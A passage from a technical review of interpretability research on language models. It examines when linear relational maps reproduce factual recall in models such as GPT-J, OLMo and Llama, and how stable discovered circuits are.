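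3. Run the model on Miles Davis again, adding $\Delta s$ to the residual stream at his last token after layer $\ell$.
4. Count the edit as a success if "guitar" is now the top token.

The matrix $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. An exact inverse would greatly amplify the directions in which $W$ has almost no effect, and these are mostly noise, so the researchers kept only the strongest 17 to 243 of the 4,096 directions, depending on the relation. They also left out $\beta$ because dividing by it made the edits too small. After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

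They call the success rate causality. For comparison, they replaced Miles Davis's vector with the real one for Cat Stevens, which is activation patching and should be about the best any such edit can do. For the relations they examined layer by layer, the calculated edit worked about as well as this replacement. Inserting the final vector $o'$ or the output vector for "guitar" at the subject's position had different effects, so the edit doesn't work just by putting the answer there.

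### Results for 47 relations

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Besides 26 factual relations, it covers common sense (the colour of a fruit), word forms (the past tense of a verb) and social biases (the gender associated with an occupation). The researchers repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of examples. These are some of the averages for GPT-J:

| Relation | LRE faithfulness | Causality |
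|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% |
| Country to largest city | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 76% | 94% |
| City to country | 44% | 89% |
| Star to constellation | 41% | 27% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Person to mother | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% |

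Hernandez and colleagues report that the map recovers the answer for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. Their threshold for a majority seems to be 60% agreement, because 22 of the 46 relations they give scores for (48%) are above 60%, while 31 (67%) are above 50%.

Linear maps failed most clearly at linking companies to their chief executives. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, or about 90 when the prompt included examples, but no linear method tested matched more than 6% of its answers. The results were poor at every layer and with every set of examples. Linear maps generally did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

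Some of the scores are less reliable than others. Only 16 countries remained for testing capitals, so each one accounts for about six percentage points of the score. For relations with two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time, so the 68% for the age associated with an occupation is unimpressive. Both tests check only the first token of the answer. The dataset's 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, because many begin with "University", so the 64% for universities is probably too high.

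The pattern is similar in other models. The researchers ranked the relations by faithfulness in each model and calculated the correlations between the rankings, with 1 meaning an identical order. The correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. Rohweder and colleagues later found almost the same extremes in OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. A relation's linearity therefore seems more stable across models than the effects of removing its neurons, which differed even between two sizes of Llama-2.

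The wording of the prompt made little difference. Four versions of the question about capitals gave scores between 84% and 87%. The map also worked about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name, as one would expect if the model enriches the subject before it processes the relation.

A map can recover a fact that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then leave the same sentence unfinished for the model to complete. The true answer was GPT-J's top token for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first 54% of the time. The model had evidently retained the fact at the subject's position while copying the false answer from the prompt.

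### Simpler maps and better ones

Hernandez and colleagues compared their map with four alternatives:

- Reading the answer directly from $s$ with the logit lens.
- Adding a fixed offset to $s$ without multiplying it by a matrix.
- Fitting a matrix by linear regression on the same eight examples.
- Estimating the LRE from the subject's initial vector, before any layer has processed it.

In every category of relation, the LRE agreed with the model more often than any of these did, so the matrix, the offset and the work of the early layers were all useful. The offset may matter less for word forms, since *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the averaged Jacobian does nearly as well without it.

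The comparison with regression is of limited value because eight pairs of vectors are far too few to determine a matrix with almost 17 million entries. The LRE gets much more information from each example, since a Jacobian contains the model's slope in every direction. This makes it efficient, but a regression with more data might find a better linear map.

Some later results suggest that a linear map can exist even where the Jacobian method fails to find one. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B would classify whole sentences. The probes predicted the models' answers about a sentence's tense very well, while the Jacobian method failed. Both methods worked when the question was whether a statement is true. These questions have only a few possible answers, and the two methods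 used different prompts, so the results don't carry over directly to facts about companies or people.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained an affine map for each relation on many more subjects. On a public set of facts from Wikipedia, the correct first token ranked highest 53% to 55% of the time in three models, while always giving the most common answer was right 14% to 18% of the time. But their own relations for people and companies don't include parents or chief executives.

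Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, did include these relations. They fitted each map to three quarters of the subject-answer pairs and measured how much closer it brought the subject's vector to the direction of the answer's vector. Landmarks' countries scored 0.94 and constellations 0.92, compared with 0.69 for fathers and 0.62 for chief executives. A map can improve the direction without making the right token the top prediction, and Lu and colleagues used different models. Still, the Jacobian method may have underestimated how linear the country and constellation relations are. The father and chief executive relations look difficult for any single linear map.

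### How closely the two tests agree

Across relations in GPT-J, LRE faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84, which Hernandez and colleagues take as evidence that the maps describe something the model uses. But the figure depends on how they chose the settings. They picked the layer and the number of directions for each relation to make the edits as successful as possible. When they chose these to maximise faithfulness instead, the correlation fell to 0.74. They also chose $\beta = 2.25$ because it gave the best agreement between the two tests, and with $\beta = 1$ the correlation was 0.58. The two measures are clearly related, but 0.84 is the most favourable estimate.

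Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, averaging 81% compared with 59%. This is unsurprising, since the edit is an easier task. It starts from the subject's real vector and uses the final vector that the model produced for the other subject, so the map only has to supply the difference between the two subjects, and the model computes the rest. The Jacobian also measures how changes to $s$ affect the output, so a small step in the right direction is bound to have some effect. The test shows that a step large enough to change the answer usually works too.

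Even for chief executives, 31% of the edits succeeded, so the subject's vector must contain some usable directions for this relation, although the map can't predict the answer from them.

### Why later layers fit worse

For athletes' sports, a map from any layer between about 7 and 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers works well, but faithfulness drops steeply in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the vector at the subject's last token collects information about the athlete in earlier layers, but is eventually used to predict the next word of the prompt, "plays". The model may then discard the information about the athlete to make room for the prediction.

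To test this, they removed the words "plays the sport of", leaving prompts such as "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". The next word after the name was then the sport, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

Another explanation also fits this result. With the full prompt, attention heads have to copy information about Messi to the last position. After that, changes at Messi's position no longer affect the answer, so the Jacobian from later layers contains little useful information. With the shortened prompt, Messi's last token is already in the last position, so nothing needs copying. The researchers similarly argue that their edits fail in late layers because earlier layers have already passed on information about the original subject. On either explanation, the drop reflects where the model keeps the information at each stage, and the relation itself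 needn't become less linear.

### What a poor fit means

The result for chief executives is poor at every layer and with several methods, which is good evidence that no single affine map from one layer reproduces GPT-J's answers there. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear procedure, and that "superficially similar facts may be encoded and extracted in very different ways". The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow if it means that the model uses different heads and neurons for different facts.

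An LRE treats everything between the subject's vector and the answer as one function, so it gives no information about the parts inside. In the invented example, the hemisphere and the driving side could depend on the same attention head and the same neurons, because one gated neuron can multiply two numbers and computing $xy$ doesn't require a separate circuit. The fit also depends on where the map starts. If an early layer adds $xy$ to the residual stream as a third coordinate, a map that starts after that layer will predict the driving side perfectly.

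This test can't distinguish between several ways the real model might be non-linear. Several heads could each read the subject linearly but at different layers, so no single layer contains everything they use. MLPs at the subject's position might still be looking up the chief executive's name after the layer where the map starts. Or the model might use one linear rule for some companies and another for the rest. Only the last case would mean that the mechanism varies within the relation.

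For constellations, the two kinds of evidence differ widely. In the smaller Llama-2 model, accuracy on this relation depends heavily on 50 neurons, which suggests that a small part of the model does much of the computation. In GPT-J, the LRE for the same relation agrees with the model only 41% of the time. These results come from different models, but they could both hold in one model, because a few neurons can compute a highly nonlinear function.

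An accurate linear map doesn't show which parts of the model produce the answer either. Capitals and largest cities both have accurate maps, but the model could retrieve them with the same attention heads or with entirely different ones. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations and concluded that the maps pick out broad properties that several relations share, such as the country something belongs to. An accurate map for "food from country" may therefore describe how the model retrieves countries in general.

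## Why linear maps fit some relations and not others

Linear maps reproduce a model's answers far more often for countries' capitals than for people's fathers, even though each country has one capital and each person has one father. Researchers have proposed several reasons for such differences: the relation may have too many possible answers, the training data may mention the fact too rarely, the answer may not be prominent enough in the subject's vector, or the test itself may be misleading.

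### The number of possible answers

Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the names of people and companies form too large a set for a model to encode linearly at a single layer, so the model may need a more complicated method that uses several layers. They didn't test this idea.

Rohweder and colleagues later compared 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B by how many subjects share each answer on average, from 1 for capitals to 189 for the continents of landmarks. The rank correlation with LRE faithfulness was only 0.36, which could be due to chance. But relations with the same average can have answer sets of different sizes. The average is about 1 for both capitals and fathers, although the dataset has 24 capitals and hundreds of fathers.

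Eight relations allow a better comparison because nearly every subject has its own answer, so the number of answers is close to the number of subjects:

| Relation | Subjects | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Singer to band | 21 | 86% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 32% |
| Superhero to real name | 100 | 50% |
| Company to chief executive | 298 | 5% |
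| Person to father | 991 | 7% |
| Person to mother | 994 | 7% |

The smallest sets fit far better, which is consistent with Hernandez and colleagues' suggestion. But those sets also consist of countries and famous singers, whereas many of the parents are obscure, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of the number of answers from the effect of their familiarity. Constellations are more informative because there are only 88, yet the map matches the model's answer for just 47% of stars.

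Having few answers can also make a map look better than it is. A map that always answered "Antarctica" would be right for 74% of the landmarks on the dataset's continent list. Christ and colleagues trained maps for 79 relations, and the maps gave the right answer for 42% of new subjects, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer. The maps did better than that strategy in 49 relations, the same in 8 and worse in 22.

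A similar problem arises when the model itself gives nearly the same answer every time. Valer and colleagues measure this with a collapse score:

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - H(\bar{p}) + \overline{H(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability distribution over the allowed answers for one input, a bar means the average over all inputs, and $H$ is entropy, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (all answers equally likely). The score is near 1 if the distribution hardly changes between inputs. It was 0.91 when Gemma-2-2B classified sentences as subjective or objective. A linear probe can reproduce a nearly constant distribution without using the sentence. Valer and colleagues' probe matched the model's top answers no better than a probe trained on shuffled vectors.

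### How often the training data mentions the fact

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. They studied 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its answer, across about 2 trillion tokens.

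They measured linearity mainly by causality, the success rate of edits, because faithfulness can be misleadingly high when a model keeps repeating one token, as models often do early in training.

Across relations, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer occur together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Causality was consistently above 90% once the average number of co-occurrences exceeded about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

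The researchers also tested eight copies of each OLMo model, saved after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. A relation that had passed the threshold in an early copy usually had a good linear map in that copy. This makes it less likely that linear maps just appear late in training, when the model is better at everything.

Constellations fit this account. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. A model can therefore learn rare facts without a good linear map for them. But some relations below the threshold do have good maps, so frequent co-occurrence isn't strictly necessary.

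Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, since they would have to train new models on altered data to show that. The correlation was only 0.42 for common-sense relations, perhaps because co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often a text expresses them. For example, a writer can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history".

Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B, where LRE faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the answer alone. They counted whole documents instead of training sequences and measured faithfulness instead of causality, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The strength of the link and which count predicts best seem to depend on the method.

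### What the subject's vector already makes available

Rohweder and colleagues' own explanation is that a map fits well if the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector before the model deals with the relation. To measure this, they built an "entity lens". For capitals, it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of reference countries and put each one into the neutral prompt "___ is known for".
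2. For each reference country $i$, save the residual stream $s_i$ at its last token after layer 17, about halfway through the model. Also calculate the Jacobian $J_i$, which estimates how a change to $s_i$ would affect the final vector.
3. Take the vector $s_e$ of the country being tested and average its differences from the reference countries, after multiplying each by the matching Jacobian:

$$\text{lens}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\, J_i\,(s_e - s_i)$$

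4. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix to rank every token in the vocabulary.
5. Separately, ask the model for the country's capital and find where its answer comes in that ranking.

The subtraction removes what the countries have in common. For Russia, it should leave associations such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" but remove "Europe". The score for a relation $r$ is

$$A_r = -\operatorname{median}_e\, \log_{10}(\text{rank of the model's answer})$$

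The model's answer typically ranks about 7th for capitals (a score of −0.85) and about 5,000th for fathers (−3.71). The lens uses no information about the relation, including its wording or examples of its answers.

Over the 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. Among relations about people, faithfulness ranges from 95% for athletes' sports to 7% for parents, so the kind of subject doesn't determine whether a linear map fits. The result suggests that a person's vector makes some attributes much easier to extract than others.

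The correlation persisted under several controls. It was 0.76 after controlling for either how many subjects share an answer or how readily the model produces the answer after generic text, and 0.78 after controlling for both. Leaving out one type of subject at a time gave values from 0.70 to 0.80.

The lens and the LRE both use averaged Jacobians from the same model, so they could fail together for technical reasons. A check without Jacobians reduces this concern. For 14 relations, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely after two neutral openings and counted how often the true answer appeared. A city's country appeared 96% of the time, a country's capital 29% and a person's father 11%. These rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the true answer was in the lens's top five. Based on the published figures, their rank correlation with LRE faithfulness is about 0.7.

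### Swapping parts of the map

If the fit depends mainly on the subject, the part of a map that acts on the subject should work for more than one relation. Rohweder and colleagues kept the part of each LRE's prediction that is the same for every subject and swapped the subject parts of the capital and largest-city maps. They tested this on 22 countries where the two cities differ, then did the same with the maps for position and sport, using 24 athletes. They also replaced the subject part with a version of the entity lens without the subtraction. The table shows how many answers were right.

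| Relation | Own subject part | Other relation's subject part | Entity lens | Fixed part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The capital map named as many capitals with the largest-city map's subject part as with its own. The fixed part evidently determines which relation the answer belongs to, while much of the subject part is interchangeable. The entity lens was nearly as good as the original for athletes but recovered far fewer answers for countries, so some of the useful information about countries must come from the relation's wording. The two relations in each pair are also very similar. Fathers and mothers would have been a good third pair, but their maps almost never give the right answer, even with their own subject parts.

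Christ and colleagues had already found such overlap more widely when they applied each relation's map to other relations' subjects. The pattern held in GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. They concluded that the maps extract broad properties. If so, maps for parents and chief executives should be poor, since their names aren't a property that many kinds of subject share.

Some of the overlap has simpler causes. Three maps for gender stereotypes scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects, which isn't much when there are only two likely answers. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

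Christ and colleagues also trained a small network to generate a map from a description of the relation. It succeeded on unseen ordinary relations only when they were very close to ones in its training set, but its maps for unseen arithmetic relations, such as "plus 6", were right 96% of the time. Arithmetic relations vary in a regular way, whereas the map for capitals gives little information about the map for fathers.

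### Weak points of the entity lens

The researchers chose each LRE's layer and scaling constant $\beta$ from 36 combinations, using the same subjects they used to report its faithfulness. Those subjects included the ones they had used to calculate the map. This reuse probably inflates the scores, especially for relations with only about 20 subjects.

The main correlation is also sensitive to a few relations. At first, the maps for presidents' birth years and election years scored perfectly because the tokenizer separates the space from the digits, so both the map and the model were predicting only a space. With these two erroneous scores included, the correlation was only 0.42.

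In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness slightly better than the entity lens in GPT-J and Mistral 7B, and clearly better in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 8B, the entity lens's correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the neutral prompt. The researchers varied the prompt because the original had done badly, so the better results for this model are partly due to trying several prompts.

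The choice of reference subjects matters too. For a group of French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when the eight reference people spoke other languages, but 665 when all eight spoke French, because the subtraction had removed the answer. Without the subtraction, the rank stayed between 55 and 82, and the overall correlation in OLMo-3-7B was slightly higher, at 0.77.

The number of possible answers may help explain why some relations depart from the trend. Linear maps fit fathers, mothers and chief executives even worse than the lens predicts, by 26 to 38 percentage points. They fit the continents of landmarks, the genders of names and people's universities better than predicted, by 24 to 29 points. Rohweder and colleagues argue that a map can do well on these better-fitting relations by choosing among a handful of answers, even if the answer isn't prominent in the subject's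 vector. Gender is a doubtful example, though, because in their figures it is far above the trend when only the model's exact answer counts, but well below it when any word for the same gender counts.

### First tokens and namesakes

The test checks only the first token of each answer, so different universities can count as the same answer, and the relation between people and their universities appears to have only a handful of answers. The model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the 59% faithfulness for this relation is weak evidence of whether the map can identify a person's university.

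Testing only the first token of each answer can't explain the poor results for parents. About 60% of the mothers and fathers in the dataset share a first token with another answer, probably because many have common first names. This should make the test easier, so a test of full names would presumably give even lower scores.

The model may also associate a name with the wrong person or thing. For Rolf Thommessen, listed in the dataset as an actor, the entity lens ranked "whistlebl" first. Rohweder and colleagues trace this to a law firm called Thommessen, known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better.

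For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave words about machining, where CNC stands for computerised numerical control. In astronomy, "Cnc" abbreviates Cancer, so a model could name the right constellation by expanding the abbreviation, without having learned anything about the star. This might be another reason models name constellations accurately even though the linear maps are poor.

### Layer, wording and model

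How linear a relation looks can also depend on where and how researchers test it. Valer and colleagues' probes could predict a model's answers about a sentence's language or tense from early layers, but their probes for truth and subjectivity worked best in the middle layers. Using a single layer for all relations, as the entity lens does, may therefore suit some relations better than others.

Rewording the question about capitals hardly affected Hernandez and colleagues' maps, but this doesn't hold for every question and model. Valer and colleagues asked models in three ways whether a statement was true, with "true/false", "valid/invalid" or "yes/no" as the possible answers. The choice of answer pair made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B but a considerable one in Gemma-2-2B. The probes also predicted Llama's answers about a sentence's language better than Gemma's, with scores of 0.98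 and 0.62.

Such differences might seem to be accidents of how each model arranges its vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, proved that under certain conditions they can't be. Suppose two models always assign the same probabilities to the next token. In the simplest case, where their final vectors have the same length and the models use every dimension, a single invertible matrix $M$ relates the vectors $f$ of the first model to the vectors $\tilde f$ of the second, so that $f = M\tilde f$. Now suppose that a relation $q$ is linear in the first model, which means that its vector for a subject $s$ followed by $q$ is

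$$f(s, q) = A f(s) + a$$

Substituting $M\tilde f$ for $f$ and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ gives

$$\tilde f(s, q) = (M^{-1} A M)\,\tilde f(s) + M^{-1} a$$

This is also a matrix times the subject's vector plus an offset, so the relation is linear in the second model too. The full theorem covers vectors of different lengths, provided the linear relationship involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the output.

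If one such model is linear for a relation and the other isn't, they must also make different predictions somewhere. But real models never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem is about final-layer vectors, whereas LREs usually start from a middle layer. The theorem makes it more plausible that linearity comes from what a model has learned, but it doesn't explain why a particular relation is linear.

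### Attributes stored in the subject's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a theory of how linear maps could arise. In the usual account, MLPs work like a lookup table, and the number of parameters they need grows in proportion to the number of facts. In the alternative, which they call geometric, the subject's vector already contains all its attributes:

$$s = [\,a_1, a_2, \dots, a_R\,]$$

Each block $a_r$ encodes the subject's answer for relation $r$. A small MLP uses the relation in the prompt to select one block. For a fixed relation, a matrix can select the same block, so a linear map should fit.

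The vector needs a length proportional to $R \log N$ for $R$ relations and $N$ subjects. Going from a thousand subjects to a million only doubles the required length, because the logarithm doubles. Doubling the number of relations also doubles it.

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. In each relation, every subject had a different answer. When training could adjust the subjects' vectors, vectors of length 128 were enough to learn every fact, and a linear map for each relation recovered the answers almost perfectly, even for subjects left out when fitting the map. When the subjects' vectors were random and fixed, the network needed vectors of length 512 to learn all 16 relations, and linear maps from them did no better than chance, so the facts had to be in the later weights.

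Further tests confirmed that the MLP acts as a selector. Changing one attribute in a subject's vector changed the answer for that relation and mostly left the subject's other answers unchanged. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors for a new set of random facts, the MLP answered many questions about those facts. When the vectors were too short, 78% to 84% of the wrong answers were another attribute of the same subject, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

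These experiments count against the idea that a large answer set rules out a linear map, since each relation had 4,096 possible answers. They also show that two models can recall the same facts while only one has good linear maps. But every fact was equally common, so the experiments can't show what happens to rare facts. In large language models, Ravfogel and colleagues found attributes that a linear map can recover from subjects' vectors, but they didn't test whether the models use such a map to select those attributes.

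### How the explanations fit together

Frequency and prominence are probably parts of the same explanation. If a text collection often mentions Michael Jordan together with basketball, a model trained on it has more chances to encode basketball in Jordan's vector, where both the entity lens and a linear map can find it. This is still a conjecture. Rohweder and colleagues did not control for co-occurrence, so we don't know whether the lens predicts anything that frequency doesn't.

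Linear maps fail for parents and chief executives, whose names are both rare and numerous, so either frequency or the number of possible answers could be the reason. The poor fit for constellations points to frequency, because there are few constellations but they seldom occur with their stars. However, Lu and colleagues' trained maps fitted constellations well, so the Jacobian method may be partly responsible for the poor fit. The number of answers probably affects the score more than it affects how the model stores the fact, because it determines how well a map can do with little information about the subject.

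None of these explanations predicts individual facts well. Within each relation, Rohweder and colleagues compared how highly the lens and the LRE ranked the model's answer for each subject. The correlations ranged from −0.40 for universities to 0.66, with a median of only 0.24. First tokens and namesakes probably account for some of this. Merullo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used the quality of the maps to estimate how often "Princess Diana" appears in GPT-J's training data. The true count was 27,094, but they estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, although the answer is the same for both.

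Familiarity may still matter within a relation. In the experiment with 22 countries, the capital map was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 added countries, which are rarer in text. It gave "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco and "Geneva" for Switzerland. The model itself named all 22 capitals correctly. It may retrieve the less familiar ones by a different mechanism, or it may use the same heads and neurons on vectors for which the averaged map is a poor approximation.

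## When different circuits mean different mechanisms

Differences between circuits are as hard to interpret as differences between linear maps. If researchers find one circuit for plain sums and another for word problems, the model may use a different mechanism for each, or the search may have picked out different parts that do the same job. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer a single mechanism from a single circuit, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms.

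### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately produced such a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using two tasks, addition and entity binding. An addition prompt is "10 + 50 =". In entity binding, the model must say which object is in which box, as in "The key is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box B contains the". They found one circuit from 600 addition prompts, another from 600 entity-binding prompts, and a third from 600 prompts split evenly between the tasks. Each circuit consists of the 5% of the model's connections with the highest average importance. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts.

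| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit barely works on the other task's prompts, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed circuit matches the addition circuit on sums and beats the entity-binding circuit on boxes. Its connections hint that it combines two mechanisms, though its faithfulness does not. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither.

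Averaging makes this possible because a connection that matters only for addition keeps half its score in an even mixture, which may be enough to keep it in the top 5% of about a million connections.

Mixing two tasks doesn't always have this effect. When Rai and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates importance more crudely than their main method, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. They still saw the original pattern in seven of the nine mixtures they tested this way. High faithfulness is therefore compatible with one mechanism or several.

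### Swapping circuits

The researchers then looked for several mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the kind of names or the number of items, and found a circuit for each variant. To test the circuit from variant $i$ on the prompts of variant $j$, they calculated how far it falls short of variant $j$'s own circuit:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = F_j(C_j) - F_j(C_i)$$

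Here $F_j$ is faithfulness on the test prompts of variant $j$. A small shortfall could be due to the choice of test prompts. To find out how large a difference this choice can produce, they drew two random samples from a variant's 200 test prompts, measured the same circuit's faithfulness on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. A swap fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise floors of both variants.

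| | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Addition only | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Swapping circuits between sums with two and three operands might work in only one direction. Solving "10 + 30 + 20 =" takes everything that "10 + 50 =" requires, plus handling a third number. A circuit for three operands should therefore work on sums with two, but a circuit for two may lack the connections that carry the third number. In that case, the mechanism for three operands includes the one for two, and the two kinds of sum share most of their computation.

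Rai and colleagues use two- and three-operand sums as their example of one-way transfer. An algorithm grouped the prompts by their importance scores, and the circuit from the three-operand group worked for both kinds of sum, while the circuit from the two-operand group worked only for two-operand sums. But their direct swaps don't show this consistently. With the main method, the two-operand circuit scored 0.90 on three-operand sums, the same as the three-operand circuit. With edge attribution patching, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.91 for the three-operand circuit. So whether the third operand seems to need extra connections depends on how researchers score them.

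The failures for addition are also very small. With the main method, no addition circuit fell more than about 3 percentage points short on another variant, including questions such as "How much is 20 plus 40?". These gaps count as failures only because the noise floors are so low, from 1.3 to 3.1 points. A failure in entity binding was much larger. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked about the last of eight boxes, the circuit for the first box scored 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit.

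The circuits from the main method work equally well on two-operand and three-operand sums, but from either the overlap between circuits or the grouping algorithm's results, one might conclude that Llama adds three numbers by a different mechanism. The circuits' overlap in connections was 0.36 for two and three operands, and 0.35 for equations and one of the wordings. Six of the seven pairs that failed in both directions had a higher overlap than these. For comparison, circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts overlapped by only 0.58, and random circuits by 0.026. The grouping algorithm separated two-operand from three-operand sums perfectly.

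The swaps can't detect every difference, however. Connections outside the circuit carry activations from another prompt, which for addition was a different sum in the same format. These activations still indicate that the task is addition, so the experiment would probably miss a difference in how the model recognises "plus" and "sum of". It would also miss a change in which neurons are active inside an MLP, because the connections link whole components.

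### Different connections, same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different do different work. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. The model sees a list of unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to supply the word that followed them in the list. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control set with a natural mix. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

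The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections found only in one band's circuits also helped with words from the other bands. A core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations from one band worked in place of those from another. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

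A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and ignoring the prompt in favour of a memorised table after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference in all six. In the copying experiment, the tests could still have missed an advantage of about one to three percentage points, or specialisation inside a component.

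The result also depends on which connections a test keeps. Suppose a circuit includes only one of head A's ten connections, the one to MLP 20. An edge-level test keeps only that connection, while a source-level test keeps all ten because head A is the source of at least one connection in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that source-level tests raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

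Source-level tests can also make different circuits look the same. If another circuit includes only the connection from head A to MLP 22, a source-level test keeps the same ten connections from head A for both circuits. Swapping the circuits will then succeed, but perhaps only because the test added nine connections to each. An edge-level test can show whether the two selected connections are interchangeable.

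A more extreme example comes from the task in which GPT-2 has to name the person who receives a drink. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two subgraphs that both do this task with perfect accuracy but overlap by only 4.1%. This is evidence against the common assumption, which the paper calls the "functional anisotropy hypothesis", that each ability has a single mechanism, or nearly so, with a special place in the network. But perfect accuracy only requires a subgraph to score the right name above the wrong one, and it could do that without reproducing how the full model gets its answer.

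If one set of prompts has two nearly separate circuits, finding different circuits for two sets of prompts is weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for them. The problem may get worse as networks get larger. Makou and colleagues cite an exhaustive search of tiny networks that found many error-free circuits for the same function, and many more in larger networks. Li and Subramani's finding that important neurons vary from prompt to prompt has the same weakness, because they compared lists of neurons without testing whether the neurons were interchangeable.

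### A better way to score connections

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method, and researchers can reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined the method that Rai and colleagues mainly used. It moves the input from one prompt to another in $K$ small steps and measures the gradient $g_k$ at each step, which is how strongly the output responds to an activation $a$. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation:

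$$\text{standard score} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

Their alternative multiplies each gradient by the change at that step:

$$\text{revised score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose the activation rises by 3 in the first step, when the gradient is 0, and by 1 in the second, when the gradient is 1. The output changes by 1. The standard score is the total change times the average gradient, 4 × 0.5 = 2, twice the real effect. The revised score is 1.

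Wu and colleagues compared circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts on three tasks, including greater-than. The revised score produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from the standard score, and usually more, but weren't consistently more faithful. The choice of score can therefore change how much circuits vary without making them better explanations of the model.

### Start years and small effects

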